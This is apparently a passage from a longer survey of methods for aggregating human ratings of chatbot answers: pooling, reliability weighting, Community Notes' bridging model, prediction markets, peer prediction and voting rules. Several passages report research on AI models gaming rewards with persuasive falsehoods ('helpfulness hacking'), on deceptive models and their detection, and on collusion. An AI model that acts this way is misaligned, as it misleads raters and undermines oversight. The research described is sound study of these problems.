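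Statisticians call a weighted average of probabilities a linear pool. The main alternative is the logarithmic pool, which averages the logarithms of the odds. Eric Neyman's doctoral thesis, *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), illustrates the difference with a monster hiding under one of three beds. One person checks under the first bed, sees nothing, and divides nearly all the probability equally between the other two. Another person does the same after checking the second bed. Together they have almost ruled out the first two beds, but a linear pool gives the third only about 50%. A logarithmic pool gives it about 95%, because a very low probability from one person affects an average of logarithms much more than an average of probabilities.

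Log-odds are a natural scale for this because they measure the strength of evidence. A person's log-odds after seeing some evidence equal their log-odds beforehand plus a term for that evidence, and the terms for independent pieces of evidence add up. A logarithmic pool averages these terms instead of adding them, so it also gives 0.7 for the four people who each say 0.7.

Forecasters often correct for this by extremising, or pushing the pooled probability toward 0 or 1. If the starting odds are even, they can multiply the average log-odds by a factor. For the four people, the right factor is 1 if their evidence is identical and 4 if it is independent. Neyman cites a 2014 study by Satopää and others in which a factor of 2 worked well on real forecasts. That factor would turn the four forecasts of 0.7 into about 0.84, which is too high if the evidence is identical and too low if it is independent,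 but a sensible compromise when nobody knows how much the evidence overlaps.

Random error is a separate reason to extremise, as Baron and colleagues (2014) explain in *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme*. Someone whose evidence supports 0.95 can err upward by at most 0.05 but downward by much more, so mistakes pull the average toward 0.5. The median avoids this problem, and arguably so does averaging log-odds.

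Satopää and Ungar (2015) extend the case for extremising to estimates on any numerical scale, which could include accuracy scores. Suppose a typical answer scores 3 out of 5, and four raters give the same answer a 4 because each has verified a different claim in it. Someone who knew about all four checks might well give it a 5. If all four raters had verified the same claim, a 4 would probably be right.

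The weak point of extremising is the choice of factor. The forum post *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts* objects that extremising adds a parameter that someone has to set. A factor that suited past geopolitical forecasts may not suit raters who all work from one set of guidelines. A formal model of which evidence people share could give a better factor, but it would need more information than the forecasts contain. Extremising also makes sense only when people are estimating a fact. If 70% of users enjoy a joke, there is no reason to adjust that figure to 84%.

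### Weighting raters by their reliability

An average gives careful and careless raters the same influence. If the developer knows how often each rater is right, and the raters' errors are independent, the best rule for choosing between two equally likely options is a weighted vote. Each rater's weight is the natural logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*), where *p* is the rater's chance of being right. A pharmacist who is right 95% of the time gets a weight of 2.94, and a layperson who is right 60% of the time gets 0.41, so the pharmacist can outvote seven such laypeople but not eight.

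Usually nobody knows these accuracies in advance. In 1979 the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a way to estimate them from the verdicts alone, for cases such as several doctors assessing the same patients. Their algorithm needs to know which verdicts came from the same rater, but it doesn't need a single verified answer. For labels of "safe" and "unsafe" it works like this:

1. Give each item a provisional probability of being safe, such as the share of raters who labelled it safe.
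2. Treat these probabilities as correct and estimate two rates for each rater: how often they say "safe" when an item is safe, and how often they say it when the item is unsafe. Also estimate what share of all items are safe.
3. Recalculate each item's probability. Start from the overall odds that an item is safe, and for each rater multiply by how much more likely that rater's label would be on a safe item than on an unsafe one.
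4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

Suppose the algorithm estimates that Ana gives the correct label 90% of the time, and that Ben and Carl each do so 60% of the time, whichever label is correct. Ana labels an answer unsafe, and the other two label it safe. If both labels were equally likely at the start, the odds that the answer is unsafe are 9 × (2/3) × (2/3) = 4 to 1, or a probability of 80%, so the algorithm chooses Ana's label. A rater who clicks "unsafe" every time has no effect on the result, because that click is equally likely for safe and unsafe items and so multiplies the odds by 1.

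The algorithm assumes that every item has one true label and that raters' errors are independent given that label. It treats any rating that differs from the inferred label as an error. This works well when careless raters make scattered mistakes, because careful raters then agree with each other more often than they would by chance. It can fail badly when many raters make the same mistake.

In a hypothetical set of 100 answers about medicines, half sound confident and half sound hesitant, and in each half 25 give the right dose and 25 the wrong one. Six lay raters label the confident answers safe and the hesitant ones unsafe. Four pharmacists label an answer safe only if the dose is right. A confident answer with the wrong dose gets six "safe" votes out of ten, so the algorithm starts with a 60% probability that it is safe. On the first pass through step 2, the algorithm estimates that the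 lay raters are right 80% of the time and the pharmacists 70%. Step 3 then combines six lay votes, each with odds of 4 to 1 in favor, with four pharmacist votes, each with odds of 7 to 3 against, and the probability that the dangerous answer is safe rises to over 99%. On the next pass, the algorithm estimates that the lay raters are almost always right and the pharmacists are right barely more than half the time.

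The example is deliberately extreme, since real lay raters don't judge by tone alone, but the failure can happen without any carelessness. The lay votes are in effect one judgment about tone that the algorithm counts six times. If the raters had explained their labels, the developer would have seen this at once. When raters don't give reasons, developers usually guard against the problem by including some questions that experts have already answered and measuring each rater's accuracy on those.

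Reliability weighting is also wrong when raters disagree about values. In the earlier case, where six raters favor direct answers and four favor referral to a pharmacist, there may be no true label for "acceptable answer", but the algorithm will infer one anyway. It may then classify the four as unreliable and reduce their influence on later questions, including factual questions on which they are as well informed as the other raters.

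### Separating quality from viewpoint

Community Notes, the fact-checking program on the social network X, uses rater histories in nearly the opposite way. Volunteers write short notes that add context to misleading posts, and other volunteers rate each note as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). X shows a note to everyone only if people who usually disagree both find it helpful. Li, De and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, give the core formula:

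predicted rating = μ + *i*ᵤ + *i*ₙ + *f*ᵤ × *f*ₙ

Here μ is the overall mean. The rater intercept *i*ᵤ is higher for people who rate most notes favorably, so their praise counts for less. The rater factor *f*ᵤ and the note factor *f*ₙ represent viewpoint, and their product is positive when a note suits the rater's side. The note intercept *i*ₙ is the support that the other terms don't explain, and it serves as the note's helpfulness score.

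Nobody specifies the viewpoints in advance. The algorithm fits all the numbers together to match the actual ratings closely, with a penalty for large values. The penalty is heavier on the intercepts than on the factors, so the model explains as much as it can by viewpoint before using the intercepts. Li and Bakker (2026) note in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* that, in practice, the rater factor lines up closely with political ideology, with negative values for left-leaning raters and positive values for right-leaning ones.

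Suppose 80 raters on the left have a factor of −1 and 20 on the right have a factor of +1. The overall mean is 0.5, everyone's rater intercept is 0, and the penalty is small enough to ignore. Two notes can then have the same average rating and very different scores:

| Note | Average rating from the left | Average rating from the right | Plain mean | Note factor | Note intercept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
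| Partisan | 1 | 0 | 0.8 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Bridging | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.3 |

A plain mean gives the partisan note a higher score because it appeals to the larger group, whereas the intercept would stay at 0 even if 99 out of 100 raters were on the left. In *Aggregation*'s simulated version of the system, the model's advantage over plain averaging was greatest for notes with a strong slant.

The penalty is the same for every note, but the influence of the data grows with the number of ratings, so a note with few ratings gets an intercept closer to zero than its ratings alone would give it. This protects against errors from small samples, but Li and Bakker point out that it also puts notes submitted late at a disadvantage.

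A developer could also apply the formula to scores for chatbot answers, because nothing in it is specific to notes. The data would have to show which scores came from the same rater, and enough raters would have to score the same answers.

The model removes support that follows the main division between raters, whatever the cause of that division. This helps if the division reflects loyalty or taste, but not if it reflects knowledge. If raters of medical answers differ mainly in whether they have pharmacy training, the model's factor will separate the pharmacists from everyone else. The model will then treat a warning that only pharmacists recognise as important as partisan and give it a low intercept. A true political claim that one side refuses to accept will also get a low intercept. Errors that both sides share will raise the intercept of any note that repeats them.

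### Community feedback as a training reward

Li and colleagues, who include members of the team that runs Community Notes, propose using the note intercept to train language models, a method they call reinforcement learning from community feedback. A reward model would predict how different types of user would rate a draft note. The system would combine these predicted ratings into an expected intercept and use that as the reward. A model trained this way should learn to write notes that people on both sides find helpful, whereas ordinary RLHF can reward whatever the larger group of raters likes.

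They foresee two main problems with this. A model that only maximises the predicted intercept may end up writing in a bland style that offends nobody, so they suggest also rewarding novelty in style or research. The model might also learn to write notes that are persuasive and neutral in tone but false, which they call "helpfulness hacking". The intercept does little to prevent this, because a false note that convinces both sides scores as well as a true one.

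Two systems have since tested parts of the idea on X. Li and Bakker built an AI note writer by prompting existing models, without training them on ratings. Between November 2025 and January 2026 it published 1,614 notes, which they compared with 1,332 human notes on the same posts, using about 108,000 ratings. On the scale from 0 to 1, they estimated that the AI notes were rated about 0.10 higher than the human notes by neutral and left-leaning raters, but only about 0.01 higher by right-leaning raters. Only 13% of the AI notes earned enough support for X to show them widely, compared with 18% of the human notes, though the AI notes appeared later and so collected fewer ratings. When the researchers recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes scored slightly higher, at 0.21 against 0.18.

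This suggests that language models can write notes with broad appeal without special training. It is weaker evidence about whether they can bridge political divisions, since nearly all of the advantage came from raters in the center and on the left.

*Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) describes X's own Community Writer, the closest thing to the original proposal. One of its two writing models is a version of Grok, the company's language model, trained further on Community Notes data. In June 2026 the Community Writer produced 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of those that X showed as helpful, while using only 22% of the volunteers' ratings.

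These figures are impressive, but they don't isolate the effect of the training, because the system also chooses which posts to write about, filters its drafts and deletes notes that get poor early ratings. Miller and colleagues describe the training signal only in general terms, as what people had previously found helpful, so it is unclear how closely it resembles an intercept reward. Success here also means approval by the Community Notes algorithm, so the figures would not show whether the model had learned to write convincing falsehoods.

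Raters on Community Notes can also tick boxes to explain their ratings, and in Li and Bakker's data 88% of ratings came with at least one tag. The core formula ignores these tags, but they revealed a problem that the scores didn't. Among ratings that were less than fully favorable, 37% of those for AI notes carried the tag "note not needed", compared with 26% for human notes. The AI writer had often taken jokes or opinions literally and corrected them. Raters were less likely to call its notes biased or poorly sourced. A developer who saw only the low ratings might have tried to improve the sources, when the main problem was that the AI wrote notes for posts that didn't need them.

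## Prediction markets

A typical contract in a prediction market pays $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't. Someone who gives the event a 70% chance can expect to gain by buying the contract below 70 cents or selling it above. This is why people often read the price as the traders' collective belief (Chen, Ruberry and Vaughan, *Designing Informative Securities*, 2012).

Traders see the running result before they add to it, unlike raters whose scores a developer averages. In the earlier example, four people start at 0.5 and each arrive at 0.7 for the chance that an answer about a medicine is accurate. In a market, the first of them moves the price to 0.70. If the other three each have separate evidence of equal strength, they raise it in turn to 0.84, 0.93 and 0.97, the right figure for four independent pieces of evidence. If all four read the same article, and know it, the last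 three correctly leave the price at 0.70.

A market can therefore account for overlapping evidence, which an average can't, but only if traders know how much of their own evidence the price already reflects. If they mistake the shared article for four separate sources, they will still push the price to 0.97.

### Paying for an honest probability

An ordinary market needs someone to take the other side of each bet, which is a problem when a question attracts few people. The alternative is to pay each person separately using a scoring rule, a formula that scores a reported probability once the outcome is known. A scoring rule is proper if people maximise their expected score by reporting what they believe, and strictly proper if every other report gives them a lower expected score.

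Some natural-looking scoring rules are not proper. Suppose a rater who reports probability *q* receives *q* dollars if the event happens and 1 − *q* dollars if it doesn't. A rater who believes the probability is 0.7 has an expected payment of 0.3 + 0.4*q* dollars, and so does best by reporting 1. The logarithmic rule avoids this by giving a score of ln *q* if the event happens and ln(1 − *q*) if it doesn't. Under this rule, the same rater has an expected score of −0.61 for reporting 0.7 and −0.76 for reporting 0.9.

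Scoring rules leave the operator with separate reports to combine. Robin Hanson's *Combinatorial Information Market Design* (2003) proposed market scoring rules to solve both this problem and the problem of thin markets. Traders take turns replacing the current probability with their own. After the outcome is known, each trader receives the score of their probability minus the score of the one it replaced. In the logarithmic version, a trader who moves the price from *p* to *q* receives *b* · ln(*q*/*p*) if the event happens and *b* · ln((1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*)) if it doesn't, where *b* sets the size of the stakes.

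The operator can also run this as a market in which a program always offers to buy and sell. Let *y* and *n* be the numbers of "yes" and "no" contracts sold so far. Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, give the two formulas that the program needs:

cost: C(*y*, *n*) = *b* · ln(e^(*y*/*b*) + e^(*n*/*b*))

price of "yes" = e^(*y*/*b*) / (e^(*y*/*b*) + e^(*n*/*b*))

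A buyer pays the amount by which the purchase increases C. Here is one trade with *b* = $100:

1. Before anyone trades, *y* and *n* are 0, the price is 0.5 and C is 100 · ln 2, or $69.31.
2. A trader wants to move the price to 0.6. For that, e^(*y*/*b*) has to equal 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, so she buys 100 · ln 1.5, or about 40.5 "yes" contracts.
3. C rises to 100 · ln 2.5, or $91.63, so she pays about $22.31.
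4. If the event happens, her contracts pay about $40.55 and her profit is $18.23, which is *b* · ln 1.2. If it doesn't, she loses the $22.31, which is *b* · ln 1.25.

If she believes the probability is 0.6, she expects to gain about $2.01. If she moved the price to 0.7 instead, she would expect to lose about 24 cents.

The operator's total loss is limited because each trader's payment subtracts the previous trader's score. The scores in between cancel, so the operator pays only the difference between the final price's score and the starting price's score. From a starting price of 0.5, the most the operator can lose is *b* · ln 2, or $69.31 in the example, however many people trade. The forum post *lmsr subsidy parameter is the price of information* interprets *b* as what the operator pays for information and argues that it should reflect how important the question is.

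Hanson (2007), in *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation*, gives another reason to prefer the logarithmic market scoring rule. It is the only such rule in which a bet on one event given a second does not change the second event's probability. For example, a trader could bet that an answer is helpful if it is accurate without changing the price of "accurate".

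### Agreement without pooled information

In 1976 the mathematician Robert Aumann proved that if two perfectly rational people have the same prior (the probabilities they held before seeing any private evidence) and their current probabilities are common knowledge, those current probabilities must be equal. Common knowledge means that each knows the other's probability, knows that the other knows this, and so on. In *False Consensus, Information Theory, and Prediction Markets*, Kong and Schoenebeck (2022) offer the intuition that two people can't both rationally go on believing that they know more than the other.

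In 1982 the economists John Geanakoplos and Heraklis Polemarchakis showed that two people with the same prior but different information will agree after a finite number of turns if they keep announcing their probabilities and updating on what they hear. They also warned that the agreed probability may not reflect all the information the two people hold between them.

In the simplest case, Alice and Bob each toss a fair coin in private, and a contract pays $1 if the coins differ. Alice sees heads and values the contract at 50 cents, because Bob's coin is equally likely to be heads or tails. She would have said the same after tails, so Bob learns nothing from her and also says 50 cents. The price never moves, although together they have enough information to know whether the contract pays. If Alice gave her reason, that her coin came up heads, Bob could work it out.

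Raters could be in the same position. Suppose an answer tells a user that ibuprofen is safe to take with a particular brand of tablet. The tablet belongs to one of two drug classes, only one of which interacts with ibuprofen. One rater knows which class the tablet belongs to, and another knows which class interacts. If each thinks the missing fact is equally likely to go either way, both give the answer a 50% chance of being right. Nobody can recover the truth from those two numbers by averaging them, weighting them or trading on them.

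An exact tie like this is rare, but near ties cause a similar problem. Suppose Alice's coin lands heads 51% of the time and both traders know it. Bob now values the contract at 49 cents if he sees heads and 51 cents if he sees tails, so Alice can infer his coin from his trade and move the price to 0 or 1. But with *b* = $100, Bob's expected profit is two cents, while Alice's is about $69. Bob may not bother to trade for so little, and a small error by anyone else would obscure the information in his trade.

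Kearns, Roth and Ryu (2025) show in *Networked Information Aggregation via Machine Learning* that machine learning models can lose information in the same way when they share only predictions. In their example, *x*₁ is a random number unrelated to the target *y*, and *x*₂ is *y* − *x*₁, so adding the two gives *y* exactly. A model that sees only *x*₁ can do no better than predict a constant. A second model that sees *x*₂ and that constant is left with an error of half the variance of *y*.

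Kearns and colleagues prove that a long enough chain of models can overcome this if every feature keeps reappearing along the chain, and on two real datasets the predictions improved quickly as the chain grew. A central model that collects one prediction from each of many separate models has no such guarantee, and its error can stay above a fixed level even when those models' features together determine the answer. A developer who collects verdicts from raters working alone is in roughly the same position.

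### Contracts that reveal what traders know

The economist Michael Ostrovsky found the exact condition, called separability, under which a price comes to reflect everything traders know, even if they trade strategically. *Information Aggregation with Costly Information Acquisition* (Galanis and Mikhalishchev, 2024) defines a contract as non-separable if there is some prior under which its value is uncertain and yet all traders, given their private information, agree on its expected value. Otherwise it is separable. If trading continues indefinitely, then in every equilibrium the price of a separable contract approaches the value implied by all the traders' information. For a non-separable contract, there is some prior and some equilibrium in which none of the traders' information is pooled.

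The contract on whether the coins differ is non-separable. A contract that pays only if both coins land heads is separable, because Alice would value it at 50 cents if her coin landed heads and at nothing if it landed tails, so her bid would reveal how it landed.

The condition is hard to use because the operator has to know what each trader might know. Galanis and Mikhalishchev prove that only two narrow types of contract are separable regardless of what the traders know. The first pays one amount in a single state of the world and a different amount in all others. The second pays its highest amount in one state, its lowest in another, and a middle amount in the rest.

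If traders can buy extra information at a low enough cost, any contract that pays a different amount in every state will pool what they know. But a yes/no contract that pays in two of four states, like the one on whether the coins differ, may still fail if information costs anything at all. The market is more accurate than the traders' average opinion under every prior if and only if the contract meets a version of the condition that allows for these costs.

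Chen and colleagues suggest offering more than one contract. In their example, a local voter knows whether a candidate will win the Iowa caucus, and an analyst in Washington knows whether Iowa will decide the election. With a single contract on the election, both value it at 50 cents and the price stays there. If the market also offers a contract on Iowa, the voter trades that one, and the analyst sees its price move and can then correct the election contract's price.

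The extra contract lets the voter report a reason. A developer could likewise offer one contract on whether the ibuprofen answer is right and another on which class of drug the tablet belongs to. But the developer would have to guess in advance which facts matter. Chen and colleagues show that even for a single event, a guarantee that works whatever the traders know can require an impractical number of contracts. (Some newer markets pay for evidence directly, which a later section covers.)

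Kong and Schoenebeck identify a large class of cases in which agreement does mean that the information has been pooled. They call pieces of evidence substitutes if they are independent once the outcome is fixed, such as several separate, imperfect tests of the same fact. Each piece is then worth the same or less after others have come out. If each of *n* traders holds information worth at most ε beyond what is already public, all their hidden information together is worth at most *n*ε.

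The coins are the opposite case, which Kong and Schoenebeck call complements, because neither coin alone gives any information about the event but the two together determine it. They prove that under the logarithmic rule, a trader's expected payment equals *b* times the amount of new information the trade reveals about the event. Alice earns nothing by revealing her coin first, while a trader who has learned the other's coin can earn the full *b* · ln 2. Revealing everything immediately is therefore an equilibrium when traders hold substitutes, and waiting as long as possible is an equilibrium when they hold complements.

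Even when pooling is complete, the final price doesn't show the evidence behind it. A price of 0.97 could come from four separate checks or from one decisive document. The trading record shows how strongly each person's evidence moved the price, but not what the evidence was.

### Traders who keep their own opinions

All these results assume that traders start from the same prior and learn from one another. In 2006 the economist Charles Manski analysed a market in which they do neither. Each trader has the same budget and stakes all of it on whichever side they think is underpriced. At a price of 0.60, buyers of "yes" put up 60 cents of each dollar at stake and buyers of "no" put up 40. The price therefore settles at 0.60 when 60% of traders think the contract is worth more than that.

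| Beliefs | Price | Average belief |
|---|---|---|
| 60% of traders believe 0.65, 40% believe 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.41 |
| 60% of traders believe 0.95, 40% believe 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.79 |

In this model, a price of 0.60 is consistent with any average belief between 0.36 and 0.84. As in a majority vote, the price depends on how many traders' beliefs are above or below it, not on how far away they are. If budgets differ, richer traders also count for more.

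### Markets that settle themselves

A more basic problem with a market on chatbot answers is how to settle the bets. A developer can check whether a dose is correct, but no event will reveal whether a cautious answer was better than a direct one. The operator could settle bets by the later verdict of an expert panel, but then traders would be forecasting that verdict, including the panel's mistakes.

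Srinivasan and colleagues propose a self-resolving market, which uses the last trader's probability in place of the outcome:

1. Traders arrive one at a time, see all earlier reports and give their own probability.
2. After each report, the market closes with a small fixed probability, so nobody knows who will be last.
3. The last trader's probability, *r*, becomes the reference.
4. A trader who moved the price from *p* to *q* receives *r* · ln(*q*/*p*) + (1 − *r*) · ln((1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*)), multiplied by the stakes. This is the usual logarithmic payment, averaged as if the event had probability *r*.
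5. The last few traders, including the one who sets the reference, receive a flat fee.

With stakes of $100, a trader who moved the price from 0.5 to 0.6 would earn about $10 if the market ended at 0.8 and lose about $2 if it ended at 0.5.

The flat fee is needed because a trader who reports just before the end could profit by misleading the person who sets the reference. If enough people with independent information report in between, their evidence outweighs any such effect. Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honest reporting is then an equilibrium. Everyone could also repeat the same number regardless of what they know, but then nobody would improve on the previous report and the payments would be zero.

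The proof assumes a common prior and evidence that is independent given the truth, and neither assumption is safe for raters. Suppose a fluent but false answer is priced at 0.7, and a pharmacist who spots the error moves the price to 0.1. In theory, later traders would infer that she has strong evidence, but in practice they might trust their own impression over an unexplained low price and raise it to 0.8. She would then lose about $134, whereas she would have made about $2.60 by moving the price to 0.8 herself. If she could attach her reason, later traders could check it. The mechanism is still only theoretical, and Srinivasan and colleagues call empirical tests the most important next step.

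### Peer prediction with language models

Self-resolving markets are a form of peer prediction, a family of methods that economists introduced in 2005. The simplest way to pay raters without knowing the truth is to reward two of them for agreeing, but this encourages them to say whatever most people would say. Peer prediction instead rewards raters for how much their reports help predict someone else's. Srinivasan and colleagues note that tests of such methods have been limited, with mixed results.

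Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, used peer prediction to evaluate and train language models. It works as follows:

1. Several models, the participants, answer the same question in their own words.
2. A separate and possibly much weaker model estimates how likely one participant's answer is.
3. The weak model reads a second participant's answer and makes the estimate again.
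4. The second participant's score goes up by the logarithm of the new estimate divided by the old one. If the estimate rises from 2% to 8%, the score rises by ln 4, or about 1.39.
5. The procedure repeats this for all pairs of participants and adds up the scores.

The method doesn't require the weak model to determine who is right. It relies on the fact that someone who has solved a tricky problem can often guess where others will go wrong, while someone who got it wrong can't reconstruct the correct solution.

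In the training experiment, the researchers first fine-tuned a model with 8 billion parameters on 50,000 deceptive answers, which made it less accurate. They then generated answers from four copies of a model, one of them instructed to deceive, and scored the answers using a weak model with 135 million parameters. Training on 120,000 pairs of high- and low-scoring answers recovered most of the lost accuracy. This worked better than having the weak model, or even a model with 7 billion parameters, judge the answers directly.

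In a separate test, peer prediction could tell honest answers from deceptive ones even when the participants were more than 100 times the size of the weak model. Direct judging was worse than guessing when the deceptive models were 5 to 20 times the judge's size.

These are strong results for a method that uses no correct answers in training. But all of the roughly 37,000 questions had checkable answers, which the researchers held back to measure accuracy, so the experiments don't cover tone or other matters of taste. They also used no human raters, and the models date from 2024. The guarantee against deception covers one participant who lies while the others are honest, and Qiu and colleagues say that collusion needs further research. Being honest here means reporting what one believes, so if most participants share a false belief, an answer that expresses it can predict the others' answers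 well.

### Market prices as a training reward

Models that forecast real events can learn from outcomes, so training on market prices is optional. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compares the two as training targets. An outcome is unbiased but noisy, because an event with a 60% chance is still recorded as either 0 or 1. For a one-off event, the market price at the time of the question is probably a better estimate of the true chance. With many similar events, the noise in the outcomes averages out and the errors in the prices matter more. A model trained only on prices would also struggle to beat the market.

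Developers have used both market prices and outcomes to train forecasting models. In a 2024 study described by Lee and colleagues, researchers combined the two by counting a forecast as correct if it was within 15 percentage points of the market price in the direction of the outcome. If the price was 60% and the event happened, forecasts from 60% to 75% counted as correct. In 2025 another team used outcomes alone to train a 14-billion-parameter model on questions from the prediction market Polymarket. The model's Brier score, the average squared gap between forecast and outcome, improved from 0.214 to 0.197. Always answering 50% would score 0.25. The model made a profit in simulated trading, but the team did not test it with real bets.

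AI forecasters now compete and trade alongside people, and each generation has come closer to the best human forecasters. In a summer 2024 test that Lee and colleagues describe, a leading model's Brier score of 0.122 was level with the general public's median forecast (0.121) but worse than that of expert forecasters (0.096). Later models consistently outperformed their predecessors in contests on the forecasting site Metaculus. Because AIs trade in prediction markets, a model trained on market prices may be learning partly from other models. If those models read the same news and had similar training, their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears.

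### Market making as an alignment proposal

Evan Hubinger's *AI safety via market making* (2020) replaces the external event with a person's considered opinion. The proposal trains two models. The market maker predicts what a person will conclude about a question, and the trader supplies arguments:

1. The market maker gives the probability that the person will end up answering yes.
2. The trader produces the argument that would move the person furthest from that prediction.
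3. The market maker sees the argument and makes a new prediction.
4. The two repeat this until the prediction stops changing.

The developer then discards the trader and keeps the market maker. If training succeeds, the market maker immediately gives the answer the person would reach after hearing every relevant argument. The trader should maximize only the payoff from its current move, because a trader that plans ahead could earn more by releasing its information a little at a time.

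The simplest version of Hubinger's proposal relies on reasons during training but outputs only a probability. Hubinger concedes that a yes-or-no answer without an explanation might not be that useful, and describes an extension that produces written answers.

The main worry is that an argument can be convincing but wrong. Hubinger hopes to limit this by letting the trader question earlier versions of itself and earn a reward for exposing an earlier lie. This works only if the person finds the correction more convincing than the lie. A commenter on the post compared the proposal unfavorably with debate, in which two models argue and a person picks the winner. A debate judge only has to recognise the better of two arguments, while market making relies on the person to reach the right conclusion from the arguments. The process may also never settle if, for every answer, some argument would change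 the person's mind.

The closest published test is *From Competition to Coordination* (Gho, Muppavarapu and colleagues, 2025), in which two copies of the same model were prompted to play market maker and trader for up to ten rounds on questions about facts, ethics and common sense. Qwen models improved by an average of 6 to 10 percentage points on each of five benchmarks. For the GPT and Llama families, the average change ranged from a loss of 1 point to a gain of 5, and two of the GPT models got worse on four of the five benchmarks.

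Gho and colleagues compared the results with each model's own first answer, so some of the improvement may come from having another chance to reason. They trained no models and used no human judge. Their experiment shows that arguing with a copy of itself can help a model answer questions, but not whether a model can learn to predict what a person would conclude after hearing all the arguments.

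## Voting rules

When no later event can show which answer is better, a developer can treat raters' judgments as votes. The choice of voting rule determines which facts about the ballots can affect the result.

*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with five people and three colours. Two people rank red first, then green, then blue. The other three rank blue first, then red, then green. Most people rank blue first, but the Borda count, one of the best-known voting rules, picks red.

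### What a rule can use

| What the rule uses | The colour example | A rule that uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Which option wins each pair | Blue beats red, blue beats green, red beats green | Copeland |
| The vote count for each pair | Blue–red 3–2, blue–green 3–2, red–green 5–0 | Borda |
| Each person's full ranking | Two red-green-blue, three blue-red-green | Instant runoff, which repeatedly eliminates the option with the fewest first choices |
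| Which options each person accepts | Unknown, because the rankings don't show it | Approval voting |

The second and third rows each contain more information than the row above. If all five people had ranked blue first, red second and green third, the first row would be the same.

Pairwise vote counts can also fail to show which option is the compromise. Suppose half the voters rank red, green, blue and the other half rank blue, green, red. Every pair ties, and green is everyone's second choice. If half instead rank green, red, blue and the other half rank blue, red, green, every pair still ties, but red is everyone's second choice. Anonymous pairwise comparisons can provide only these counts, because they don't show which choices came from the same person.

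Approvals contain information that rankings don't. If the three people who rank blue first would also accept red, and the other two accept only red, then red has five approvals and blue has three. If everyone accepts only their first choice, blue wins 3–2. The rankings are identical in both cases. However, approvals don't show which of two accepted options a person prefers.

Like the verdicts discussed earlier, none of these ballots shows how strongly people feel or why.

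### Borda and Copeland

The Borda count is named after the eighteenth-century French mathematician Jean-Charles de Borda. With three options, each first place earns two points, each second place one, and each last place none. Red gets 2 × 2 + 3 × 1 = 7 points, blue gets 3 × 2 = 6, and green gets 2 × 1 = 2.

Pairwise votes give the same totals. Red has five votes against green and two against blue, seven in total. Dividing each colour's total by the ten votes it could have won gives 0.7 for red, 0.6 for blue and 0.2 for green. The result is the Borda score, the average probability that someone prefers an option to a randomly drawn alternative. Under idealised conditions, standard reward models rank responses by this score.

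The Copeland rule counts how many head-to-head comparisons each option wins. Blue wins two, red one and green none. Blue is also the Condorcet winner, meaning a majority prefers it to each other option. Copeland always picks the Condorcet winner if there is one, but Borda sometimes doesn't.

Borda's choice of red is defensible, since everyone ranks red first or second, while two of the five rank blue last. Halpern and colleagues describe Borda as favoring broadly acceptable responses and penalizing polarizing ones. They also note the classic criticism that this can reward bland responses over distinctive ones.

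The weakness of the Borda count is that its result depends on which options are on the list. With only red and blue, blue wins 3–2. Adding green, which everyone ranks below red, gives red five more votes and blue only three, so red wins 7–6. This matters for chatbots because a model generates the options by sampling, so the list is partly random.

Maura-Rivero and colleagues reproduced this effect by training a small language model on 2,048 simulated comparisons. After standard RLHF, the model nearly always answered blue when the data covered two colours, and red when the data covered all three.

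Developers can also change the voting rule without intending to. Many projects replace a split vote with the majority's choice before they train the reward model. Halpern and colleagues point out that the reward model then follows Copeland instead of Borda. In the colour example, this step would change the winner from red to blue, even though it looks like data cleaning.

### Cycles and Arrow's theorem

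Majority votes can also fail to produce any winner. Suppose Ana ranks red, blue, green; Bob ranks green, red, blue; and Carla ranks blue, green, red. Two of the three prefer red to blue, two prefer blue to green, and two prefer green to red, so each color loses to another. This is called a Condorcet cycle, and it can occur even when each person's ranking is consistent. Both Borda and Copeland give a three-way tie in this example.

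No reward model can match all three majorities, because red would need a higher score than blue, blue than green, and green than red. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) proves that if no pair ties and the majorities form no cycle, some set of scores matches every majority.

It is less clear how often cycles occur in practice. When Liu and colleagues simulated random mixes of the six possible rankings of three responses, about 6% of the mixes produced a cycle. They also proved that at least one cycle becomes almost certain as the number of responses grows. But the proof assumes that raters draw their rankings at random from a shared distribution in which no response is overwhelmingly better than the rest. Even a cycle among three terrible responses counts, though a developer could ignore it.

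Some apparent cycles are noise. If nobody has a preference and the majority for each pair is effectively a coin toss, three responses will form a cycle a quarter of the time.

The economist Kenneth Arrow showed that the difficulty goes beyond any particular rule. In its standard form, his theorem covers rules that turn every possible combination of individual rankings into a complete and transitive collective ranking, with at least three options and a finite number of voters. If such a rule places X above Y whenever every voter does, and its order of X and Y depends only on how each voter orders those two, then it has a dictator, a voter whose every strict preference becomes the collective one.

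Designers usually give up the second of these requirements, known as independence of irrelevant alternatives. Borda violates it in the colour example, where adding green reverses the order of red and blue. Copeland also violates it, though not in that example.

Another option is to rule out some combinations of rankings. Suppose raters disagree only about length, and each prefers answers closer to their own ideal length. With an odd number of raters, majority votes on pairs then never form a cycle. But real raters disagree about much more than length. A third option is to return a set of probabilities instead of a single ranking.

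### Maximal lotteries

The maximal lottery rule treats the vote as a game between two players, who each choose a response without seeing the other's choice. The first player's payoff is the share of raters who prefer her response minus the share who prefer her opponent's. The opponent's payoff is the negative of that, so the game is zero-sum. Players can choose at random, with any probabilities. A maximal lottery is a set of probabilities that gives a player an average payoff of at least zero, whatever the opponent does.

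In the colour example, the best strategy is to play blue every time, because no other colour beats it. With Ana, Bob and Carla, the game works like rock-paper-scissors. A player who always chose the same colour would lose to another colour, but choosing each colour a third of the time breaks even on average.

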